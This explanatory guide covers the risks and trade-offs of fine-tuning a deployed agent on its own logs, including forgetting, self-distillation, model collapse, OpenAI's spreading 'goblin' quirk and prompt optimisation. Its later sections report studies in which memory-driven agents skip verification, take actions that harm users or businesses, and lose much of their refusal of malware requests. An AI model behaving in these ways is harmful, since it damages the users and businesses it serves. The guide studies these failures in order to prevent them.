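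The shop should therefore train on each month's episodes about once and then collect new ones. Its data will still be slightly stale because labels take a week to arrive, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not study training that keeps collecting new data but learns from it late. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence was not always linked to forgetting. A rising *D* is a good reason to check for lost skills, but a low *D* doesn't prove that the agent has kept them.

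### Learning from a better-informed copy

Filtering can't teach the agent something it never does, such as completing a new courier's claim form. Staff could write demonstrations, but training on that outside data would cause forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a demonstration in its prompt. Another copy, the student, writes an answer without the demonstration, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The student thus learns from the demonstration while training on text it wrote itself (on-policy text).

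On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model, which serves as the teacher in self-distillation, had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. When one model was trained on three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill deteriorated once training on the next began.

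The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. It also depends on a teacher that can make good use of a demonstration, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. Students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had no text in front of them. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. The same kind of leak occurs when a developer strips the production prompt from the logs.

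*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) independently proposed a similar method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback, such as error messages, instead of a demonstration. The paper reports that, on a coding task, SDPO learned more relative to how much it forgot than the GRPO algorithm did.

Training on one task is a weak test of what happens over many rounds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. GRPO ended above the original model in every category. In a version of SDPO where the teacher followed the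 student more quickly, performance collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero.

Wang and colleagues trace the failures partly to a loop between teacher and student. The teacher's weights follow the student's, so when the student copies a quirk of format or reasoning, the next teacher has it too and passes it on more strongly. Each response contains hundreds of tokens, all of them training targets. On-policy text doesn't prevent this, because the teacher still determines what the student learns at each point in the text.

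Performance fell most on tasks moderately similar to the training task. After SDPO training on mathematics, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7%, while performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. If this carries over to agents, the refund shop should worry more about exchanges and warranties than about, say, translation.

Other work suggests that copying the teacher too closely can cause problems. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) links failures in reasoning models to suppressing forks, the points where the reasoning could go another way. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that methods in this family usually use the teacher itself as the target, and reviews cases where full imitation harms abilities the model already had.

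### Replaying old data, adapters and restarting

A developer can also limit forgetting without changing the learning method, most directly through replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the new data. If 20% of the training set is warranty questions, a training step that makes warranty answers worse raises the loss. However, replay protects only what its examples cover, and a developer building on someone else's model doesn't have that model's original training data.

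The shop can use the original model as a substitute by asking it a broad range of questions and training the new version towards its answers. In their self-distillation work, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a repair of this kind after ordinary fine-tuning, and it restored only part of what the model had lost.

If the shop uses an adapter, it can recover forgotten skills by switching the adapter off. It could also use one adapter for refunds and none for warranties, as long as it can sort the tickets first. But the model can still forget skills while an adapter is on. An adapter's small size is not much reassurance, because weight changes were among the poorest predictors of forgetting in the digit experiment. Transformer describes adapters as suited to small updates but not to large changes of skill.

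The shop can also turn an adapter down instead of off. Wang and colleagues tested this idea on a model they had trained with SDPO on mathematics, by adding only half of the weight change to the original weights:

$$W = W_0 + s\,(W_1 - W_0), \qquad s = 0.5$$

With a LoRA adapter, halving α applies the fine-tuning change at half strength. In one experiment, this raised GPQA accuracy from 58.7% to 62.3%, almost the original level. A refined version that kept only the strongest components of the change raised the score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4%, against 81.6% originally, but competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%. The average over ten tests hardly moved, so half strength mainly traded some of the new skill for some of the old ones.

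If the shop restarts from the original model in every round, each version is only one fine-tuning run away from the original. Forgetting in October's version does not carry over to November's. But to keep what the model learned in earlier rounds, the shop has to retrain on all its past episodes each time. Over twelve monthly rounds, it would process 78 months of data, compared with 12 if it kept updating the latest version.

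Restarting also means training the original model on episodes that later versions wrote. This may matter little if those versions have stayed close to the original. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on the output of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. But such episodes may partly explain why fine-tuning made Shao and colleagues' coding model less safe than reinforcement learning did.

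No one seems to have directly compared replay, adapters and restarting on the same agent. The shop can combine all three by training a new adapter on the original model each round, using a pool of past episodes and some general questions that the original model has answered.

### Higher scores from fewer solutions

An agent can keep every skill its developer tests and still become less resourceful. If it solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

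$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose an agent solves each of ten tasks 40% of the time. Its first-attempt score is 40%, but with eight attempts it would solve 98% of them. After several rounds of training, it always solves six of the tasks and never solves the other four. Its first-attempt score has risen from 40% to 60%, but its eight-attempt score has fallen from 98% to 60%. At the refund desk, this loss would show up when the agent's usual approach fails. If the courier's tracking service were down, for instance, the agent would no longer try anything else.

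In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked for this pattern in three open models repeatedly trained on their own answers to questions in common sense, mathematics and programming. First-attempt accuracy generally rose. For example, LLaMA-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on school mathematics over five rounds of fine-tuning on correct answers. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

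They then drew 50 answers to each problem from one of the models, Mistral-7B, and measured how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations used. All three kinds of variety fell over the rounds, in both correct and incorrect answers. Models trained on school mathematics with supervised fine-tuning also got worse at a harder set of algebra problems. A variant that learned from pairs of right and wrong answers improved on the algebra set overall, but the gap between its performance on the easiest and hardest problems widened.

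To find out what the later versions had learned, Wu and colleagues also gave the first version up to 64 attempts at each problem that only a later version had solved. It solved nearly all of them, which suggests that training had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for common sense than for mathematics, because the common-sense questions are multiple choice and 64 guesses will almost always include the right option.

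*Beyond Human Data* had reported more favourable results in December 2023. Its filtered self-training improved mathematics and coding without making the model worse at other tasks, although it needed some care to avoid overfitting. The model still solved fewer problems on its first attempt than it could within k attempts (pass@k).

There is little evidence on agents. When Cursor trained Composer 2 by reinforcement learning, both its average and best-of-several scores rose. In Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, which included choosing the right tool call, the trained model outscored the original at every number of attempts up to 128. Narrowing can therefore be avoided, at least with those methods. Neither result comes from an agent fine-tuned over many rounds on its own filtered logs, which is the case closest to the 2024 experiments.

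### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Variety can shrink even when the filter doesn't favour any kind of episode. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that when models train indiscriminately on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, the tails of the original distribution, which hold the rare cases, disappear. The paper calls this model collapse. Each generation sees only a finite sample of the previous one's output, and a case missing from that sample can't be learned from it.

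Customers at the refund desk keep bringing unusual tickets, so rare requests are less likely to disappear from the training data than the agent's rare responses. Suppose the agent offers a partial refund in one episode in 2,000, and these episodes pass the filter as often as any others. A month's 7,000 kept episodes would contain 3.5 of them on average, with a 3% chance of containing none. If every new version exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training data, the number would vary randomly from round to round until it reached zero, and then stay there. The chance that partial refunds had vanished from the data by the twelfth round would be 60%. A real model generalises from similar cases and won't lose a behaviour so completely, but no step in the loop corrects a decline.

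These losses depend on each round's data replacing the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original real data. A simple case shows why. Suppose each round estimates a single average from *n* new samples, drawn around the previous estimate with variance σ². After *t* rounds, the variance of the estimate is

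$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

When data accumulates, round *i* supplies 1/*i* of the pool, so its random error is scaled by 1/*i* and adds 1/*i*² of the first-round variance to the estimate. The total variance therefore never exceeds 1.65 times its first-round value, however many rounds there are. After twelve rounds, it is about 1.6 times that value, compared with twelve times if each round's data replaces the previous round's.

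This protects the shop against bad luck but not against a biased filter. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used synthetic data without human filtering and left the effects of such filtering to future work. In the earlier example, pooling all past rounds slowed the spread of immediate refunds but did not stop it. A shop that accumulates data should include episodes from the original version or from staff in the pool, since these have been through the fewest rounds of selection.

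### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

Earlier models can also leave quirks in the data that later models amplify. The best-documented commercial case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. The company did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

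Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the mentions, because they seemed to be rising from one model to the next.

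OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. The company did not intend this preference. It wanted a playful style, and creature metaphors apparently scored well as examples of one.

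Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. Shared weights would produce this pattern. If training raises the log-odds of a rare word by δ in every context, it multiplies the word's probability by about *e*<sup>δ</sup>, whatever its starting value. A rise from 1% to 3% in one setting would go with a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% in another, where few people would notice it.

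OpenAI then reused model outputs as data for supervised fine-tuning, in a loop resembling the refund shop's. Some of those outputs contained the tic, and fine-tuning on them made it more likely to appear in later outputs. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

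OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the figures above, replacing Nerdy responses with ordinary ones would cut mentions by about two thirds, so the drop doesn't show that the weights had changed. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without one. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to reduce the mentions.

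The company wrote this account itself and reports no training run that left out either the Nerdy reward or the reused outputs. There is a good case that both contributed to the spread, but the account doesn't show how much each did. The timing is better established. The company made its first count in November and found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when it was already training the next model.

If a shop retrained its agent every month and took three months to trace a habit, it would train about three more versions in the meantime. The pool of old episodes that protects against model collapse would also keep the contaminated ones, so retraining the original model on that pool would teach the habit again until someone removed them. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but a tendency to skip the policy check has no keyword, so the shop would have to look for it in the sequence of tool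 calls.

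## When fine-tuning beats prompting

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, erase skills and carry quirks from one version to the next, so the refund shop should first check whether it could get the same improvement without training. Staff can rewrite the agent's instructions, or a program can rewrite them and test each draft. The software can also add whole past episodes, or short notes drawn from them, to the prompt.

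The shop should compare the fine-tuned agent with the best agent it can get by prompting, which may be much better than the one its present prompt produces. If the agent often fails to ask for a photograph of the damage, training on 7,000 episodes might correct this, but so might adding one sentence to the prompt.

### Optimised prompts against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompts by trial and error. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and shows a language model the full record of each attempt, with the score and any written feedback, such as an error message. The model then proposes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set. It keeps every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one validation task, so a prompt with one useful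 strategy can be kept even if its average score is mediocre.

"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GRPO trained a LoRA adapter with 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used 3,936 on average.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several searches (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
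| Instruction following (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating without leaking private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA gained most on the two tasks that involve searching for documents. One prompt it wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini on HotpotQA instructs the model to use the second search to look for what the first one missed, a strategy that is easy to put into words. Instructions probably help less with competition mathematics, the only benchmark where GRPO won. Its lead there was about two of the 30 problems.

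GEPA also received written feedback on why an attempt failed, while GRPO received only a score. Some of GEPA's advantage may come from that feedback rather than from prompting, since OpenClaw-RL and SDPO use feedback of this kind to train weights. If the refund shop's reviewers write comments like "refunded the wrong order", a prompt optimiser can use them directly, but a success filter discards them.

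### Notes and past episodes in the context

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that stores what an agent learns as a list of short notes. A language model reads each episode and extracts lessons, which ordinary code adds to the list. Each note has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of refinement as closely related to optimising instructions, since both change only the text the model reads.

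Adding notes one at a time avoids a failure that Zhang and colleagues observed in another system, where a model rewrote all the notes at every step. In a single step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes.

On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored an average of 42.4% with the original prompt, 46.0% with worked examples, 46.4% with a prompt from GEPA and 59.4% with ACE's notes. Even without correct answers to learn from, ACE reached 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code ran. Feedback was poorer on a task that involved labelling terms in financial documents. When ACE updated its notes during that test without correct answers, accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 67.3%. Notes therefore need reliable feedback, as training data does, and a customer's silence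 is weak feedback for both.

These experiments did not include fine-tuning. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prompting and fine-tuning on a newer small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four settings, making 16 attempts at a time. Only attempts made before the agent had learned anything from a task counted towards the score, so improvements had to come from earlier tasks. One version kept successful past episodes in its context, another updated a LoRA adapter with GRPO, and a third did both. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five task orders.

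| Setting (tasks) | No adaptation | Weight updates | Past episodes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one code repository (22) | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files through apps (21) | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Simulated laboratory (22) | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing queries to one database (44) | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Past episodes alone raised the average by 20.6 points, compared with 8.2 for weight updates alone. Using both raised it only 2.2 points more than past episodes alone, which could be chance given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. The training method also mattered, since SDPO, the self-distillation method that learns from feedback, averaged slightly below the unadapted agent when used without past episodes.

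The advantage of past episodes disappeared in the database setting, which had twice as many tasks as the others. Weight updates may need more tasks to catch up, although one setting isn't enough to establish that. The refund shop keeps 7,000 episodes a month, far more than would fit in a prompt, and training can use all of them. The results are therefore a better guide for an agent in its first weeks than for one with a year of logs. They also come from training on fresh, automatically graded attempts instead of live logs.

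### What weight updates add to written rules

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and training in one system. When the agent fails, a language model writes a short rule, such as "back up a file before changing it", and the software adds relevant rules to the prompt for later tasks. While the user is asleep, away from the keyboard or in a meeting, the system trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning.

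MetaClaw discards episodes from before the latest rules took effect, because training on them would penalise the agent for mistakes that a rule had already fixed. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* contrasts this with OpenClaw-RL, which uses all its feedback directly for training. The refund shop faces the same problem whenever it edits its prompt, since the older episodes show how the agent behaved under the old instructions.

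Xia and colleagues tested the system on simulated office work, with 30 days in the first part and 14 in the second. In the table, accuracy is the average score over all questions, and "files correct" is the share of file tasks whose output passed every automatic check.

| Model and method | Part 1: accuracy | Part 1: files correct | Part 2: accuracy | Part 2: files correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
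| Kimi-K2.5, original | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, rules and training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2, original | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, rules | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

In the first part, rules improved Kimi's accuracy but did not help it complete any more files correctly. One task required a log entry with four fields. A rule told the agent how to format the time, but the agent still left out the list of changes until weight updates made it produce all four fields. Before training, the refund shop can test whether prompting is enough by adding the missing rule to the prompt and running the agent on the tickets it used to get wrong. If the agent now handles them correctly, the shop doesn't need to train it. If it still breaks the rule in one case out of five, training may make it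 more consistent.

Training slightly lowered Kimi's score on multiple-choice questions. The experiment did not include training without rules, so it can't show whether the rules were still necessary after training. Xia and colleagues warn that the size of the gains may not carry over from their simulated office to real work.

They emphasise that Kimi with rules and training almost matched the original GPT-5.2 on the first part. But GPT-5.2 with rules scored higher than the trained Kimi on all four measures. They trained only Kimi because the method needs a cloud training service set up for the particular model. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that many developers can't fine-tune the largest or best models. Developers often have to choose between a strong model with a good prompt and a weaker model they can train.

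Developers can also optimise prompts and weights together, as Soylu and colleagues did in BetterTogether in 2024. MetaClaw and the experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues both suggest changing the prompt first, since that takes effect immediately, and training only if the remaining errors justify it.

### Conditions that favour each method

Rules and facts that may change are better kept in text than trained into the weights. If the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, staff can edit one line and the agent reads the new rule on the next ticket. A model fine-tuned on thousands of episodes under the old policy may keep approving returns on day 20, especially if the developer removed the policy from the prompt before training. Zhang and colleagues add that people can read stored notes and delete any that are outdated or private. A fact that training has spread across the weights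 can't be deleted this way.

Prompts also transfer to a new model better than adapters do. Agrawal and colleagues used the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, so about three quarters of the gain carried over. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on. When that model is replaced, the shop still has its old episodes, but they are no longer on-policy, and it must pay for another round of training and testing.

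With few examples, prompting usually has the advantage. GEPA needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best results, not counting those used for validation. But detailed corrections can make a small training set useful for fine-tuning too. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) adapted Qwen3.6-35B to individual people who each completed 20 tasks with it. For some people the system wrote notes, and for others it trained an adapter to prefer the corrected final version to the agent's first attempt.

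Both methods helped. With notes, the agent's unaided first attempt at data visualisation met 86.9% of a person's criteria, compared with 77.0% for the original model. With weight updates, it met 81.1%, compared with 69.0%. Different people tested each method, so these figures can't establish which is better. The gains show that 20 sessions can be enough when people correct the work itself, but a log of tickets marked "closed" contains much less information per episode.

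Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference in running costs. On writing tasks, the agents with trained weights read 62.6% fewer input tokens than the agents with notes, and on data visualisation they read 88.3% fewer. They also wrote slightly less than the original model, while the agents with notes wrote more. This favours fine-tuning when customers are waiting for a reply or volumes are high enough for small savings to add up.

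Small models are cheap to run, and training can sometimes make one good enough to replace a more expensive model. Small models may also need help writing useful notes. Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the notes because the open models they tried did not write them well enough. But not every small model is a good candidate for training. In the experiments with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, prompts and past episodes did better on average than training.

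Fine-tuning makes most sense when the task is stable, the shop has many episodes with reliable scores, and the agent keeps making mistakes that a clear instruction doesn't fix. Strict output formats often meet these conditions, because software can check every example. Refund decisions meet fewer of them, since policies change and the seven-day rule is unreliable.

### How many episodes pay for a round

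If one round of fine-tuning costs *C* and saves *s* on each later episode, compared with the best prompted version, the number of episodes needed to recover the cost is

$$N = \frac{C}{s}$$

*C* includes computing and the staff time for curation and testing. If *C* is an illustrative $6,000 and fine-tuning saves $0.02 per ticket, the shop breaks even after 300,000 tickets. At 10,000 tickets a month, that would take two and a half years, and the shop would probably have changed its policy or its model by then. Retraining every month would cost $6,000 a month and save $200. To break even, it would have to save $0.60 per ticket.

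The two cents could come from a shorter prompt. Suppose the agent calls the model ten times per ticket, and training would remove the need for 4,000 tokens of instructions and notes in each call. At $0.50 per million input tokens, those 40,000 tokens cost $0.02. But many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, a practice called caching. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that caching reduced the cost of input tokens by 82.6%. With the same discount, the shop would save only about a third of a cent per ticket and break even after roughly 1.7 million tickets.

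Savings on tokens are often less important than the quality of the agent's decisions. If *c* is the running cost per episode, *q* the share of tickets handled correctly and *v* the cost of a mistake, then

$$s = (c_{\text{prompt}} - c_{\text{tuned}}) + v\,(q_{\text{tuned}} - q_{\text{prompt}})$$

If each mistake costs the shop $4 and fine-tuning raises *q* by five percentage points, the shop saves another $0.20 per ticket and breaks even after about 27,000 tickets, or less than three months. If *q* instead falls by half a percentage point, the extra mistakes cancel the two-cent saving. The shop therefore has to measure *q* by checking decisions against its policy, not by the seven-day rule.

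The cost of a round should also include the expected loss from a bad release. If fine-tuning adds a 5% chance of a failure that costs $20,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per round, and the break-even point rises from 300,000 to 350,000 episodes. A new prompt needs testing too, so *C* should include only the extra testing that fine-tuning requires.

A company that runs the same agent for many shops can spread these costs. With 30 shops this size, it would handle 300,000 tickets a month and recover the $6,000 in one month, even at two cents a ticket. This helps explain why retraining every few hours might make sense for Cursor even though monthly retraining is a poor investment for a single refund desk.

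### Drift without changing the weights

An agent's behaviour can also drift when its weights stay fixed, because the model reads past episodes and notes in its context. In the database tasks studied by Mirtaheri and colleagues, agents with past episodes in their context increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. On the last task in one run, such an agent skipped this check in all 16 attempts, while the original agent and the one trained with GRPO always ran it. No version solved that task, but over the whole set, the agents with past episodes submitted more wrong answers than the original agent.

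Past episodes can save an agent from repeating some work, such as looking up how an app's commands work, but each new ticket still needs its own checks. A refund agent with many approved claims in its context may stop looking up the policy, just as it might after fine-tuning. In the database tasks, adding GRPO to past episodes brought the checks back towards their original level, so weight updates can sometimes correct a habit that comes from the context.

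Shao and colleagues give an example close to the shop, in which an agent's memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds nobody requested. They tested this kind of behaviour with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good feedback before but now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a model told a person who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the histories to create a conflict, so the result shows that models are susceptible to the problem but doesn't measure how often it happens in use.

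#### Refusals can weaken too

Shao and colleagues also studied a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious software fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its harmful completion rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This drop in refusals is larger than most seen after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, although the models and tests differed, so the results aren't directly comparable.

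*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* tests whether a longer prompt might have distracted the model regardless of what it contained. In the experiment, web agents collected experience only from harmless tasks, and the software added the three most relevant items to the prompt at each step. On a set of harmful browser tasks, the harmful completion rate rose in all seven models, for example from 37% to 50% in GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% in Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

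In a second version, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, and GPT-4o's harmful completion rate reached 51%. When the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, almost the same as with neither. The other models showed the same pattern on this test, so the content of the experience mattered more than its length. Retrieving more items at a time made the agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

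The researchers also read cases where the added experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the browser tasks, at most 17% of these changes happened because the experience fixed the agent's output format, letting it finish a task it had failed before. Most came from examples that encouraged the agent to carry on and act. On the household tasks, better formatting accounted for up to 39% of the changes, so greater skill explains more of the harm there.

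Adding records of refusals to the memory reduced unsafe behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. The refund shop would need to test its notes on both unsafe and harmless requests, just as it would test new weights. It can undo a bad note more easily than a bad training run, but a memory that updates after every ticket changes the agent thousands of times a month. The shop can control these changes by collecting new notes separately, testing them as a batch and adding them to the live agent only if they pass.

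## What to measure before training

If the refund shop has improved its prompt, still sees the same mistakes and decides to train, it should first measure how the current agent behaves and what the kept episodes contain. Some of this becomes impossible later, because order records change, providers withdraw old models, and staff who have seen the new version's scores can't set a fair limit for it.

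### Saving the baseline

The shop will compare the fine-tuned agent with a baseline version that runs on the best prompt staff could find. Staff can use training tickets to search for that prompt, but using test tickets would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

The shop has to save everything that affects the agent's behaviour or its score, including the weights, the prompt, any stored notes, the tools and their descriptions, the code that connects them, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a product's behaviour can change without a visible change to its code, for instance when a provider releases a new model version or someone updates the documents the model searches.

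The save should include the graders too. Suppose a second language model judges whether each decision follows the policy. October's agent scores 81% and November's 84%, but the judge's provider released an update in between. The new judge scores the same decisions three points higher, so the agent hasn't improved. If the shop kept October's episodes in full, the new judge can rescore them. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate thousands of training sets in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, and they note that changing the judge means rescoring the whole collection.

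The tools must also return what they returned at the time. If the agent looks up an October order in December, the record may already show the refund. Barton describes this problem in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has an agent that investigates failures in those systems. Rerunning old investigations on live systems didn't work, because the systems changed and the monitoring data expired, so Datadog saved a snapshot of each case for the agent to investigate later.

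The first snapshots contained little beyond the data that explained the failure, so the cases were too easy. Datadog had to discard many of them and build new ones that included unrelated services and errors. The change lowered the agent's pass rate by roughly 11% and the number of test cases by 35%, but Barton reports that the results then predicted performance in real use. A snapshot for the refund desk should likewise include the customer's other orders and the policy pages that don't apply.

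Before training, the shop should restore the saved baseline and run it again. If the new score differs from the original score by more than the usual variation between runs, the saved copy is missing something.

### Keeping test tickets separate

A faulty batch of kettles can produce dozens of almost identical tickets. If the shop picks its training tickets at random, most test tickets from that batch will have a near-duplicate in the training set. For a ticket in a group of *g* near-duplicates, when a share *t* of all tickets goes into training, the chance of this is

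$$1 - (1-t)^{g-1}$$

With 80% of tickets in training, the chance is 80% for a pair, 96% for a group of three and 99.8% for a group of five.

Test tickets that nearly duplicate training tickets raise the fine-tuned agent's score but not the baseline's. Suppose 60% of the test tickets are near-duplicates. The fine-tuned agent gets 95% of those right and 75% of the others, for a score of 87%. The baseline gets 78% of both kinds right. The fine-tuned agent scores nine points higher overall, although it is three points worse on tickets unlike those it trained on.

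To avoid this, the shop can set aside a fifth of its customers and never train on their episodes. The test set consists of those customers' tickets from after the last training date. At 10,000 tickets a month, this gives about 2,000 test tickets a month. The developer of a coding agent would set aside whole repositories instead, since two tasks from the same repository often involve the same files.

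Some near-duplicates will remain, because different customers report the same faulty kettle in different months. Live traffic contains such repeats too, so the shop can keep these tickets and report the agent's score on them separately. A high score there and a low score elsewhere would suggest that the agent has learned particular cases.

The shop should test the agent on each month's new tickets to see how it handles current requests, and on a fixed set of old tickets to detect drift across many rounds. It should also leave part of the test set unread until the final comparison, because staff who read failed tickets and fix the failures one by one gradually fit the agent to the test.

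### Running the baseline several times

An agent's score changes from run to run even when nobody has changed anything. On an expense task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

A score over many tasks varies less, but still enough to mislead. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three coding models, each with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran each version once could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement.

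A small difference early in an episode can change its outcome. Two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in only one file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Both runs had the temperature set to zero, which should remove chance from the choice of tokens, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's average performance. One model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a test at zero would have underestimated its performance at the recommended setting. The shop should test at its production settings, even though results will vary between runs.

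Repeated runs also show how reliable the baseline is. In one combination, the model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. The refund shop should record all three figures. Consistency matters because a customer gets one attempt, and a fall in the at-least-once figure after training would show the loss of alternative solutions described earlier.

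Noise makes the best of several new versions look better than it is. If the shop trains five equally good versions and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 1.7 points too high. To avoid this, the shop can pick the best version using one set of tickets and then measure it on the unopened set.

### How many test tasks are enough

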